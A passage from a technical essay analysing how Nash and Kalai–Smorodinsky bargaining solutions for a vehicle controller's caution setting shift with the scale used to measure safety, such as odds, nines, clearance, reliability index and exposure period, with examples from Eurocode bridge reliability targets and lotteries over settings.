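Swapping a and g leaves the equation unchanged, so the frontier is symmetric, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point on it where a = g. The Nash solution is the same point. This doesn't follow from symmetry alone, because the frontier bends inwards, and a symmetric curve of that kind can have two points with the highest product ag, one on either side of the middle. But the equation makes ag largest where the sum a + g is smallest, and for any given product the sum is smallest when a = g. Both solutions therefore give a = g = 1/11.

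Other convex scales do not have this property. In *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, Zhang and Zhang (2014) consider two players dividing a cake, where one player's utility is the square of its share. The Nash solution gives that player 66.7% of the cake and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 61.8%. (They call the squared utility concave, but it is convex.) The frontier is √a + g = 1, which changes when a and g are swapped.

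Which solution moves further also varies from problem to problem. For convex problems, *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes the Nash solution as tending to react more strongly when one player has an advantage. The cake example follows that pattern even though it is not convex, but in the vehicle example measured in nines, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves further. The same paper cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as some evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky. With odds, an arbitrator does not need to choose between the two rules.

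### When the best setting gets better

The geometric mean gives equal weight to the best attainable failure probability and the old controller's, so cutting the best attainable probability by a factor of a hundred cuts the agreed failure rate by a factor of ten. In the table, the old controller stays at one failure in ten and only the most cautious setting improves.

| Failure probability at t = 1 | Agreed failures per 1,000 missions, both rules | Operator's share of its largest gain |
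|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 | 9.1% |
| One in ten thousand | 3.2 | 3.1% |
| One in a million | 0.32 | 0.32% |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.01% |

When safety was measured in nines, the Nash solution stayed near 37 failures per thousand however far the floor fell. In odds it no longer does, and as the floor falls, the safety party ends up with everything under either rule. Under both rules, the safety party now has an incentive to overstate the reliability of the best setting.

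If the floor is exactly zero, the Nash rule has no solution. The failure probability is then 0.1(1 − t), the safety party's gain in odds is 10t/(1 − t), and the operator's gain is 1 − t, so the product of the gains is 10t for t < 1. At t = 1, the odds are infinite and the operator's gain is zero, so the product is undefined. We could exclude this setting with nines, but doing so does not help here, because for every remaining setting there is a slightly more cautious one with a higher product.

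### The same encoding for everyone

So far the safety party has bargained in odds and the operator in plain units of benefit, and this mismatch seems to cause the problem. An obvious remedy is for both to use the same encoding, so that any distortion affects them equally.

To test it, both parties need a requirement that can succeed or fail. Replace the operator with a road authority that wants the vehicle not to stop dead in traffic, which cautious vehicles do more often. The probability of such a stop on a mission rises from 0.01 at t = 0 to 0.04 at t = 1:

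q₂ = 0.01 + 0.03t.

The safety party's failure probability is q₁ = 0.1 − 0.099t, as before. If the parties do not agree, each gets its worst value, which is 0.1 for the safety party and 0.04 for the other party.

On the probability scale, the gains are 0.099t and 0.03(1 − t). The constant factors don't affect either rule, so both choose t = 0.5, which gives failure probabilities of 0.0505 and 0.025. If both parties use odds, both rules choose t = 5/6, which gives failure probabilities of 0.0175 and 0.035. The road authority's improvement is then two thirds smaller than on the probability scale, even though both parties use the same scale.

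To see where 5/6 comes from, let r be a party's best failure probability divided by its worst. For the safety party r₁ = 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and for the road authority r₂ = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If a and g are now the two parties' normalised gains in odds, the earlier expression for a gives

a/(1 − a) = r₁ × t/(1 − t),

and the same steps for the road authority, whose best setting is t = 0, give

g/(1 − g) = r₂ × (1 − t)/t.

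Multiplying the two equations removes t and leaves r₁r₂ on the right, so the frontier is symmetric again and the earlier argument puts both solutions at a = g. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

t/(1 − t) = √(r₂/r₁).

For these numbers that is √25 = 5, hence t = 5/6. Each party then has 1/21 of its largest possible gain in odds.

Only the ratios r₁ and r₂ appear in the formula, so odds favour the requirement whose failure probability can fall by the larger factor, regardless of how many failures that prevents. Here that is the safety party's requirement, whose failure probability can fall by a factor of 100, compared with 4 for the road authority's. If instead one party's failure probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the other's from 0.01 to 0.0001, the parties would meet halfway on probabilities, at 0.6 and about 0.005. With odds for both, t is 0.124, so the first party's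 failure probability falls only to 0.75, while the second's falls to about one in 750.

*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, helps explain why the shared scale does not cancel. It notes that the Nash rule does compare people in one respect, by weighing one party's marginal utility, as a fraction of its total gain so far, against the other's. Switching from probability to odds multiplies this fraction by W/q, the factor by which the party's failure probability has already fallen. At t = 0.5 that factor is 1.98 for the safety party and 1.6 for the road authority. The fractions were equal on the probability scale, so on the odds scale the safety party's is larger and the setting has to rise.

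Applying the same nonlinear change to both parties' utilities leaves the outcome unchanged in some problems, which may be why the remedy sounds plausible. In the tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs uses, replacing both sides' utilities with their square roots leaves the tariff at 1/2. That problem is symmetric before and after the change, since each side's share runs from 0 to 1. Two requirements expressed in odds have this symmetry only if r₁ = r₂.

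The parties also would not arrive at a neutral scale if they could choose their own. The table gives the setting that both rules select for each pair of encodings.

| | Road authority uses probability | Road authority uses odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety party uses probability | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Safety party uses odds | 0.909 | 0.833 |

The safety party wants a high t and does better with odds whatever the road authority does. The road authority wants a low t and also does better with odds. Both therefore pick odds, which leaves the road authority worse off than if both had used probabilities. In the tariff negotiation, the same incentive does no harm because both sides declare their least concave utility and still split evenly.

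### Rules for a common scale

Expressing both parties' utilities as odds does not solve the problem, because neither rule uses the fact that the two scales match. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) distinguishes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which treat utilities as numbers with no concrete meaning, from rules such as the egalitarian one, which assume that utilities have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, changing the unit or zero of either party's scale independently does not affect the agreement, which depends only on the shape of each party's curve over its range.

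Two other rules do use a common scale. The egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains over disagreement, without rescaling them. The min–max rule ignores disagreement and minimizes the larger of the two failure probabilities. The next table applies all four rules to the safety party and the road authority, both using the scale in the first column.

| Scale both parties use | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Min–max |
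|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.698 |
| Nines | 0.552 | 0.647 | 0.431 | 0.698 |
| Odds | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.559 | 0.698 |

Equalising gains also gives results that depend on the scale, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do. An equal gain in probability means preventing the same number of failures per thousand missions, whereas an equal gain in nines means cutting failures by the same factor. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, shows that any two-party solution satisfying four conditions must equalise gains on some increasing rescaling of the utilities, but someone still has to choose that rescaling.

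Only the min–max column does not change, because both requirements fail on about 31 missions in a thousand at t = 0.698, and applying the same increasing function to both parties' numbers keeps equal values equal. In social choice theory, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) make this invariance an axiom in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Their axiom, coordinality, requires that the collective ranking of outcomes stay the same when one increasing function transforms everyone's utility. Together with five other axioms, including anonymity and a strong Pareto principle, it singles out leximin, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by favouring the next worst-off. *Ordinal Interpersonal Comparisons in Bargaining* (1983) uses a similar condition, independence of common monotone transformations.

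In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) explain how control engineers should choose a rule for combining agents' costs. If the costs are meaningful up to one common increasing transformation, the engineer should minimise the largest cost. If each agent's cost has its own arbitrary unit and zero, the engineer should maximise the product of improvements over a fixed benchmark outcome, which is the Nash rule, possibly with weights. On this account, "the same encoding for everyone" is a sound assumption, but it supports minimising the largest cost, not the rule it has been paired with.

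In return, the min–max rule requires a stronger judgement, namely that a failure of one requirement is exactly as bad as a failure of the other, so a vehicle stopped in traffic counts the same as a failed mission. Its outcome can also be as lopsided as the one odds give, in the opposite direction. For the two parties whose failure probabilities run from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first has the higher failure probability at every setting, so min–max chooses t = 1. This gives the first party its best value, 0.4, and leaves the second at its worst, 0.01.

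## Safety margins and the length of the exposure period

A safety party can state its requirement without mentioning probability. It can ask for clearance, such as half a metre between the vehicle and whatever it passes, or for a long run of missions without an accident. Both requests can change the bargaining outcome, although neither looks like an encoding, since the first is a length and the second is a yes-or-no condition.

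### Clearance and the drift it has to absorb

Suppose the vehicle fails when it scrapes a parked car. The controller plans a clearance of m, wind and steering error push the vehicle sideways by an amount X on each mission, and it makes contact if X is larger than m. The failure probability is then

q = P(X > m),

which nobody can work out from m alone. If the drift is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 cm, a clearance of 40 cm fails on 2.3% of missions. On a wet road that doubles the standard deviation, the same 40 cm fails on 15.9%.

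The standard deviation itself turns out not to matter to either bargaining rule. For normal drift with standard deviation σ,

m = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − q).

Structural engineers call Φ⁻¹(1 − q), the "margin" in the earlier table of encodings, the reliability index β. Clearance is therefore an affine function of β, and σ only sets its unit, so σ cancels out of the bargaining solution. If the settings cover the same range of failure probabilities on the wet road as on the dry one, the parties agree on the same failure probability on both, with twice the clearance on the wet road.

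The shape of the drift's distribution does matter. Suppose large drifts follow an exponential tail, P(X > m) = C·exp(−m/s), where C and s are constants. Solving for m gives

m = s ln C − s ln q,

which is an affine function of the number of nines. The same tape measure now reads a different encoding.

Any continuous, increasing encoding is a clearance for some pattern of drift, namely the one whose cumulative distribution function is the inverse of the encoding. The table shows five patterns. Each caution setting has the same failure probability as before, from 10% to 0.1%, and the clearance is the amount needed to produce that probability. The third column compares the extra clearance needed to reduce failures from 1% to 0.1% with the extra needed to reduce them from 10% to 1%.

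| Drift over the relevant range | Clearance is affine in | Second step ÷ first step | Nash: failures per 1,000 | Kalai–Smorodinsky: failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Success probability | 0.10 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Normal | Reliability index | 0.73 | 41.2 | 32.1 |
| Logistic | Log-odds | 0.96 | 38.8 | 28.8 |
| Exponential tail | Nines | 1.00 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Power-law tail, P(X > m) = c/m | Odds | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

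The normal row is the only new one. Measuring clearance in standard deviations, the safety party starts at β = 1.2816 with the old controller and could reach 3.0902. The Nash product is proportional to (β − 1.2816)(q − 0.001), with q = Φ(−β), and it peaks where

q − 0.001 = (β − 1.2816) φ(β),

φ being the standard normal density. The solution is β = 1.737, so q = 0.0412 and t = 0.594. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the normalised gains are equal when

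(β − 1.2816)/1.8087 = (q − 0.001)/0.099,

which gives β = 1.850, q = 0.0321 and t = 0.686. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, the two clearances are 35 cm and 37 cm.

Heavier tails in the distribution of drift favour the safety party. When large drifts are fairly common, the last reductions in the chance of failure take a lot of extra clearance, so a party that measures safety in centimetres of clearance appears to gain a lot from those reductions.

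Whether a scale is straight or bent depends on what the other party gives up along it. In the running example, the operator gives up the same benefit for every failure avoided. If it instead gave up the same benefit for every extra centimetre of clearance, then with normal drift, bargaining in clearance would split the range of clearances evenly, at 44 cm and about 14 failures per thousand. The probability scale would now shift the outcome, this time towards the operator, to 27 failures per thousand under Nash and 32 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

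### Who knows the tail

For the vehicle, a log of ten thousand missions would probably be enough to distinguish normally distributed drift from exponentially distributed drift, because the relevant failure probabilities go down only to one in a thousand. The distinction is much harder to make when the relevant events are rarer.

Road bridges are a case where margin does count nines, at least on one side of the calculation. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, model traffic on a 50-metre span with a slow and a fast lane, using a model calibrated with measurements from a Dutch motorway. The number of times a year that the load exceeds L kilonewtons per metre is, in their fit,

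exp(18.5 − 0.37L).

Each additional 6.2 kN/m of capacity cuts that rate by a factor of ten, whatever the starting capacity. If only traffic varies, spare capacity in kN/m is therefore equivalent to a number of nines, expressed in a different unit.

The analysis models a bridge's strength with a lognormal distribution and its self-weight with a normal one. Self-weight makes up 70% of the load on the concrete bridge and 30% on the steel one, so an extra kN/m of safety margin may not reduce the probability of failure equally on both. The traffic load expected once in 12,500 years, 75 kN/m, comes from the model, because no one has observed loads at the far end of the traffic curve.

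Engineers deal with this partly by convention. *Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, instructs them to compute failure probabilities from standardised types of distribution and to test any departure from these against representative data. This makes different engineers' figures comparable. It also means that a party bargaining in metres or kilonewtons has accepted an assumption about the tail of the distribution, even if it has not examined that assumption.

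### A comfortable distance

People who ask for clearance often stop caring about it at some point. A cyclist may hate being passed at 25 cm and be content at 40 cm, with no interest in 60 cm. The natural way to write this down is to cap the margin, so that the safety party's utility rises with clearance up to the comfortable value and stays flat above it. (A capped margin is not strictly an encoding, since it no longer rises everywhere, but both rules can still use it.)

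| Comfortable clearance | In standard deviations | Nash: failures per 1,000 | Kalai–Smorodinsky: failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.09 at best | 41.2 | 32.1 |
| 50 cm | 2.5 | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| 40 cm | 2.0 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| 30 cm | 1.5 | 66.8 | 74.4 |

A cap at 50 cm or 40 cm does not change the Nash solution, which is 35 cm without a cap. The cap has no effect on the Nash product at clearances below it, and beyond it the product falls because the operator keeps losing while the safety party gains nothing. When the cap is below 35 cm, the product rises up to the cap and then falls, so the Nash solution is exactly the comfortable clearance at which the cap is set.

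The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution behaves differently because the cap lowers the safety party's ideal value. With a 40 cm cap, the party's largest possible gain is 0.718 standard deviations instead of 1.809, so each centimetre makes up a share of that gain two and a half times as large. The agreed clearance falls from 37 cm to 33 cm, and the failure rate rises by more than half. The new rate matches the 50.5 found on the plain probability scale only by coincidence. The uncapped agreement was already below 40 cm, so the safety party loses by admitting that it doesn't care about clearances it would not have obtained anyway. If it knows that the arbitrator uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, it therefore has a reason to conceal the cap.

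### The reliability index in building codes

Unlike clearance, the reliability index has a fixed relation to probability, because JCSS computes it from the failure probability P_f alone, whatever distributions produce P_f. JCSS calls the success probability an "equivalent" measure. Both measures rank structures in the same order, but the choice between them can change the bargaining outcome.

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, set their targets in β. The first-generation basis of design, EN 1990, has three reliability classes, and de Vries and colleagues list the recommended minimum for each over one year and over fifty. For the middle class, the two numbers are these:

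| Period | Target β | Failure probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 770,000 |
| Fifty years | 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 14,000 |

If failures in different years are independent, the two rows require nearly the same level of safety, even though one number is lower. A structure that just met the one-year target would then survive fifty years with probability (1 − 1.3 × 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰, which corresponds to β = 3.83.

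The current edition is EN 1990-1:2023, part of a second generation of Eurocodes. The British version, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2023), incorporates an amendment of March 2026, but the first generation remains the normal standard in the UK until 30 March 2028. The second generation keeps the fifty-year figure of 3.8. Formichi, who chairs the responsible committee, gives it as the "central" reference value in the slides *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (2025), with national authorities deciding the target. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026) report in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* that the new concrete code also uses 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary design. The one-year figure of 4.7 above is from the first-generation table.

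Formichi's slides also give a rule of thumb, P_f ≈ 10^(−β), which treats β as a number of nines. It overstates the failure probability by a factor of about two at β = 3.8 and by a factor of fifteen at β = 4.7, which corresponds to 5.9 nines. The error hardly matters on a slide meant to convey an order of magnitude, but the rule would be a poor way to convert one party's utility into another's.

JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes one-year β targets from 3.1 to 4.7, depending on how bad a failure would be and how expensive it is to prevent. These targets come from cost–benefit analysis, which compares the price of extra material with the expected loss. Expected loss is proportional to the failure probability, so engineers using this analysis value safety in terms of probability and use β to report the result.

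The choice of scale matters when calibrating a code. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) looked for safety factors that would bring 810 design cases as close as possible to a target, measured by squared distance in β. Under one of the code's existing formulas, the cases ranged from β = 2.4 to β = 4.5. With a target of 3.8, the weakest case counts four times as much as the strongest. If they had used squared distance in failure probability, it would have counted about 14,000 times as much, and the optimisation would have mostly been about improving the weakest designs.

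Their choice is defensible, since they also wanted to stop wasting material on structures stronger than they need to be, and that waste almost disappears when measured on the probability scale. But the choice affects what people build. The optimised factor for snow loads rose from 1.5 to 2.35. Formichi reproduces a warning against such a jump, on the grounds that the theory is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

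### One mission or a hundred

Using probability as the only scale, instead of metres, nines or β, doesn't remove the problem. The safety party's utility would then be the chance that a particular event happens, and the party would still have to say which event.

So far the requirement has been "no failure in a mission". Let the safety party ask for "no failure in a hundred missions" instead. The agreement is still one definite setting, used on every mission. If missions are independent, the party's utility changes from p to

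p¹⁰⁰.

With the old controller this is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000. At the most cautious setting it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. The function is so convex that its slope is about 30,000 times greater at 99.9% reliability than at 90%. The outcome must therefore move towards the safety party.

The Nash rule maximises (p¹⁰⁰ − 0.9¹⁰⁰)(0.999 − p). The disagreement term is so small that we can drop it, and setting the derivative to zero leaves

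100(0.999 − p) = p,

so p = 99.9/101 = 0.9891. The failure probability is q = 0.0109, at t = 0.900. The Kalai–Smorodinsky condition is

(p¹⁰⁰ − 0.9¹⁰⁰)/(0.999¹⁰⁰ − 0.9¹⁰⁰) = (q − 0.001)/0.099,

which gives q = 0.0183, at t = 0.825.

| Requirement: no failure in | Nash: failures per 1,000 missions | Kalai–Smorodinsky: failures per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mission | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 missions | 44.2 | 44.8 |
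| 100 missions | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 missions | 2.0 | 4.4 |

In the last two rows, the Nash column follows q = (1 + 0.001N)/(N + 1), which applies when the old controller would almost never get through a period of N missions. At this q, a period has roughly one expected failure on top of those that even the most cautious setting would produce. A party that asks for a hundred missions without a failure has a one-third chance of getting them, compared with 0.6% under the single-mission agreement.

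The Nash solution moves further than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here, whereas it moved less when safety was measured in nines. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky setting, one fewer failure per thousand missions raises the chance of completing a hundred missions without a failure by about 10% and reduces the operator's gain by about 6%. This change increases the Nash product, so the Nash solution is more cautious than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

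A hospital that needs one urgent delivery cares about p, while a company that loses its licence at the first accident in a hundred missions cares about p¹⁰⁰. Each probability is a proper von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the party that states it, so neither version of the requirement distorts that party's preferences. Both parties rank settings by safety in the same order, and an arbitrator who sees only these rankings could not tell the parties apart. Under the Nash rule, however, one ends up with a vehicle that fails about five times as often as the other's.

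Applying the same period to everyone does not keep the outcome fixed, just as using shared odds did not. If the safety party and the road authority from the earlier example both ask for a hundred missions without incident, the setting moves from 0.5 to 0.88 under Nash and to 0.73 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

### When the period drops out

On some scales, the length of the exposure period doesn't affect the bargaining outcome. The expected number of failures in a hundred missions is 100q, so a party that cares about the total number of accidents, not just whether one happens, gets t = 0.5 for any period. The logarithm of the success probability also gives the same outcome for any period, since ln(p¹⁰⁰) = 100 ln p and the factor of 100 only changes the unit.

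A party that values clearance in centimetres has the same utility for one mission as for a hundred, because clearance doesn't depend on the period. If the party instead values an engineer's margin above the worst load in the period, whether the period's length matters again depends on the noise. De Vries and colleagues model the highest traffic load in a period with a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for maxima. When the period lengthens from one year to fifty, the distribution's centre moves from 50.0 to 60.6 kN/m and its spread stays at 2.7 kN/m. Every bridge loses the same 10.6 kN/m of margin, which shifts the zero point of the scale and doesn't change the outcome under either bargaining rule.

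The period also matters little when failure is rare enough. If years are independent and a bridge's annual failure probability lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, the slope of its fifty-year survival probability changes by only half a percent across that range. Fifty-year survival is then almost exactly one minus fifty times the annual failure probability, so switching between one year and fifty hardly changes the bargaining outcome when safety is measured in plain probabilities. The period matters more for the vehicle because its old controller would fail about ten times in a hundred missions.

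All the figures for longer periods assume that years are independent, which de Vries and colleagues consider unrealistic for structures. A bridge that is weaker than its designers thought is weak every year, and its self-weight stays the same from one year to the next. One Dutch requirement for existing bridges is β = 3.3 over thirty years, which would mean an annual index of about 4.2 if years were independent. For their concrete bridge, the lowest annual index is 3.7, in the first year, because a bridge that has survived for a while is probably not one of the weak ones. Roughly a fifth of the thirty-year risk falls in that first year.

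Deterioration can concentrate risk near the end of a structure's life, which is one argument given for annual requirements. A single limit for the whole lifetime allows safe early years to offset a final year with a risk that society would not accept.

The vehicle's exponent also depends on whether its failures are independent across missions. If they come from independent gusts of wind, the exponent is 100. If they come from a software flaw that shows up on every mission or never does, and q is the chance that the flaw is present, a vehicle that completes one mission completes all hundred. The exponent is then 1, and the longer requirement leaves the bargain at t = 0.5. Most real controllers presumably have both kinds of failure, so the parties would need to know how failures cluster before they could tell how much a demand for a hundred clean missions would change the bargain.

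## Randomising between policies

Every agreement so far has been a single caution setting used on every mission. Nash also lets bargainers settle a dispute with a coin toss or any other chance device, and he remarks that a fair bargain may itself be a random draw that decides who gains. His theorem depends on allowing this, and so does much of the case for using his rule.

### What convexity does in the proof

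A set of utility pairs is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose one agreement gives the parties gains of (3, 12) and another gives (9, 4). If the utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern, a fair coin toss between the agreements is worth the midpoint, (6, 8), and changing the probabilities gives the other points on the line between them.

Allowing a coin toss between agreements ensures that the Nash solution is unique. Both agreements have a Nash product of 36, but the toss has a product of 48. Whenever two different agreements have the same product, a toss between them has a higher one, so two can never tie for the highest product.

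Nash uses convexity again to show that his axioms lead to this point. He rescales the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product has gains of (1, 1). No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because the line from such a pair to (1, 1) would also be feasible and would contain points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore lies within a larger symmetric region bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the choice of (1, 1) in that region, and contraction independence then requires the same choice in the original set.

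For the delivery vehicle, the set of gains includes, as is usual, every pair that falls short of a reachable one. This set is convex if the safety party's normalised gain a(t) is a concave function of the setting t. That holds for the logarithm of success and for the success probability, whose frontier is a straight line, but not for the other encodings. At t = 0.5 the operator gets half its largest gain, so if the set were convex, the safety party could get at least half of its own. It gets only 20% of its largest gain on the normal-noise margin, 15% in nines and 1% in odds.

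When safety is measured in odds, Nash's proof fails at the rescaling step. Both rules give each party one eleventh of its largest gain, so rescaling that agreement to (1, 1) moves the fastest setting to (0, 11), whose sum of 11 exceeds the proof's limit of 2. The odds solution still has the largest product of gains of any single setting, but Nash's theorem no longer implies that his axioms select it.

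### Bargaining over a non-convex set

In *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) survey how both rules work without convexity. They note that assuming lotteries and expected utility would restore convexity, but that many researchers have questioned both assumptions.

The Nash rule can still be derived from its axioms if a rule may return several agreements. Xu and Yoshihara prove that efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence, restated for such rules, again single out the agreements with the largest product of gains. The central step needs no lottery. Multiplying the first party's gains by 4 and the second's by 3 turns the tied agreements (3, 12) and (9, 4) into (12, 36) and (36, 12). These are mirror images, so a rule that ignores the parties' names must choose both if they are the only two available.

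Choosing both agreements treats the parties alike, but neither agreement gives them equal gains. Nash's symmetry axiom secures both kinds of fairness on convex sets, but here only the first is met. Researchers have proposed several ways to break the ties. Suppose there is a third agreement worth (6, 6), which also has a product of 36. Xu and Yoshihara's "equitable" version picks the tied agreement whose worse-off party has the largest share of its ideal gain, which is (6, 6). Qin, Tan and Wong instead require a rule to select a single agreement and keep Nash's other requirements. For two parties, they find exactly two such rules, and each always lets the same party choose among the tied agreements.

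The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives one answer if the parties can discard utility. In the three-agreement example it gives (4.5, 6), half of each party's ideal gain. The parties reach that point by adopting (6, 6) and discarding 1.5 units of the first party's gain, which helps nobody. The axioms that uniquely determine the rule on these sets therefore require only that no alternative is better for *both* parties. This waste cannot occur with the vehicle, because every increase in caution helps one side and harms the other.

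The single-setting results for nines, odds and margins therefore have some theoretical support, and in each case only one setting has the largest product. But Xu and Yoshihara assume that each party's utility is cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful. Nash derived cardinal utility from choices among lotteries. Anyone who rules out lotteries needs another reason to treat the step from one nine to two as equal to the step from two to three.

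### A coin toss between the extremes

Suppose the parties can agree on a lottery over settings, and the safety party's gain is the expected value of its encoding, a(t). If the encoding is strictly convex, a(t) is below t at every setting between the extremes. The safety party's expected gain is then at most the average of t, and the operator's is one minus that average. The two gains add up to at most 1, and they equal 1 only when the lottery puts all its weight on t = 0 and t = 1.

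If the two parties' gains add up to at most 1, the product that Nash maximises is largest when each gain is one half. Kalai–Smorodinsky requires equal gains, and the largest possible equal gains are also one half each. Both rules therefore choose a coin toss between the fastest setting and the most cautious one. The table compares the 50% each party gets from the coin toss with what it got from single settings.

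| Safety party's scale | Nash, single setting: safety party | Nash, single setting: operator | Kalai–Smorodinsky, single setting: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-noise margin | 25% | 41% | 31% |
| Log-odds | 22% | 38% | 28% |
| Nines | 21% | 37% | 27% |
| Odds | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| No failure in 100 missions | 37% | 10% | 17% |

Both parties score higher with the coin in every row, and this holds for any smooth, strictly convex encoding. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky the single-setting gains are equal and add up to less than 1, so each is below one half. Under Nash, the operator's gain is below one half because t is above 0.5. The safety party's gain satisfies a′(t)(1 − t) = a(t) at the solution, and a convex curve lies above its tangents, so

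1 = a(1) > a(t) + a′(t)(1 − t) = 2a(t).

A fair coin toss between the policies with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 gives an overall failure probability of 0.0505, the same figure that both rules gave on the plain probability scale. When safety is measured in nines, the coin toss raises the safety party's score under the Nash rule from 21% to 50% of its largest possible gain, even though the failure rate rises from 38 to 50.5 per thousand missions.

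The amount of curvature also no longer matters. The odds and nines scales led to very different single settings, but they lead to the same coin toss. Volij and Winter describe the same effect for two people who enjoy gambling and have a dollar to divide. However strong their taste for risk, the Nash solution gives the whole dollar to one of them, each with probability one half.

de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, isolates the reason with a problem that has only three outcomes: nobody gains, the first party gains a prize, or the second party does. Each party then has only one sensible way to rank lotteries, since more chance of its own prize is always better. Attitudes to risk have nothing to act on, and both rules give each party an even chance. The vehicle's old controller, fastest setting and most cautious setting form a problem of this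 kind. A convex encoding scores the intermediate settings so low that the parties never use them, which reduces the whole problem to those three outcomes.

With the logarithm of success, the intermediate settings score better than lotteries between the extremes, so the outcome stays at about 51 failures per thousand. An encoding that is concave over part of the range and convex over the rest can lead to a lottery between an extreme setting and an intermediate one. Log-odds have this shape for the unreliable vehicle, whose success probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The Nash rule then chooses a 31% chance of the most cautious setting and a 69% chance of a setting that succeeds 27% of the time. Overall success rises from 43% to 47%, but the operator's share of its largest gain falls from 59% to 54%, so allowing lotteries doesn't always help both sides.

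### Two scores for the same coin

Tossing the coin and using t = 0.5 are equivalent for a party that cares about one mission. Either way, the vehicle fails with probability 0.0505 and the operator expects half its largest benefit. However, the safety party's gain in nines is 15% of its maximum at t = 0.5 and 50% with the coin.

The gap comes from averaging the two encoded scores instead of encoding the overall probability under the coin flip. The last column of the table gives the failure rate of a single setting whose score equals that average.

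| Scale | Average of the two scores | Score of the overall probability | Failures per 1,000 implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-noise margin | 2.19 | 1.64 | 14.4 |
| Log-odds | 4.55 | 2.93 | 10.4 |
| Nines | 2.00 | 1.30 | 10.0 |
| Odds | 504 | 18.8 | 2.0 |

The two methods give contradictory rankings. A setting that fails on 15 missions in a thousand has 1.82 nines. The coin ranks above this setting if we average its nines (2.00), but below it if we calculate nines from the coin's overall failure probability (1.30). If the party wants its one mission to succeed, the second ranking is right, because failure is more than three times as likely with the coin.

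Always applying the encoding to the overall failure probability removes the contradiction, but lotteries then add nothing to the bargaining set. Failure probability and operator benefit are both linear in t, so any lottery over settings gives the same pair of numbers as its average setting. The set remains non-convex, since lotteries justify a convex set only when the utilities are linear in probabilities, as de Clippel points out. The results for single settings still hold, but Nash's original theorem doesn't support them. Always averaging the encoded scores is also consistent, and it makes the set convex and restores the theorem. However, the encoding then has to describe how the safety party actually ranks lotteries over settings, and the bargaining outcome is the coin toss. The safety party therefore can't cite Nash's theorem for the agreement of 38 failures per thousand reached when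 safety is scored in nines, because allowing the lotteries that the theorem relies on would replace that agreement.

Even on the probability scale, where t = 0.5 and the coin flip score the same, someone may prefer the definite setting. One of de Clippel's axioms requires a rule that accepts an agreement to also accept any other that both parties like equally well. He concedes that bargainers might reject this axiom because they think lotteries should be avoided where possible. A version of the Nash rule that picks a definite outcome whenever one is available satisfies all his other axioms. This exception to the axiom seems reasonable for a vehicle on public roads.

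### One toss for a hundred missions

Some parties would have good reason to ask for the coin. Take the company that loses its licence at the first accident in a hundred missions. Its utility for a setting is the chance of a clean hundred, and if one toss fixes the setting for the whole period, its utility for the toss is the average of the two chances:

(0.9¹⁰⁰ + 0.999¹⁰⁰)/2 = 0.452.

The 45% is the actual probability of the event the company cares about, so there is no inconsistency. The best single setting under the Nash rule gave that event a 33% chance and left the operator 10% of its largest benefit. With the coin flip, the operator expects 50% of that benefit.

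Tossing the coin before every mission, rather than once, gives each mission a 0.9495 probability of success and reduces the chance of a hundred missions without an accident to about 0.6%. Even a second toss after fifty missions roughly halves the chance, to 23%, and a toss every ten missions reduces it to 1.8%. The operator's expected benefit and the expected number of accidents, 5.05, are the same in every version. A clean record requires every mission to succeed, so a single toss helps the company by concentrating the accidents in one of its two outcomes. The company can expect ten accidents, and will almost certainly lose its licence, if the toss selects the fast setting, but can expect only 0.1 accidents if it selects the cautious one.

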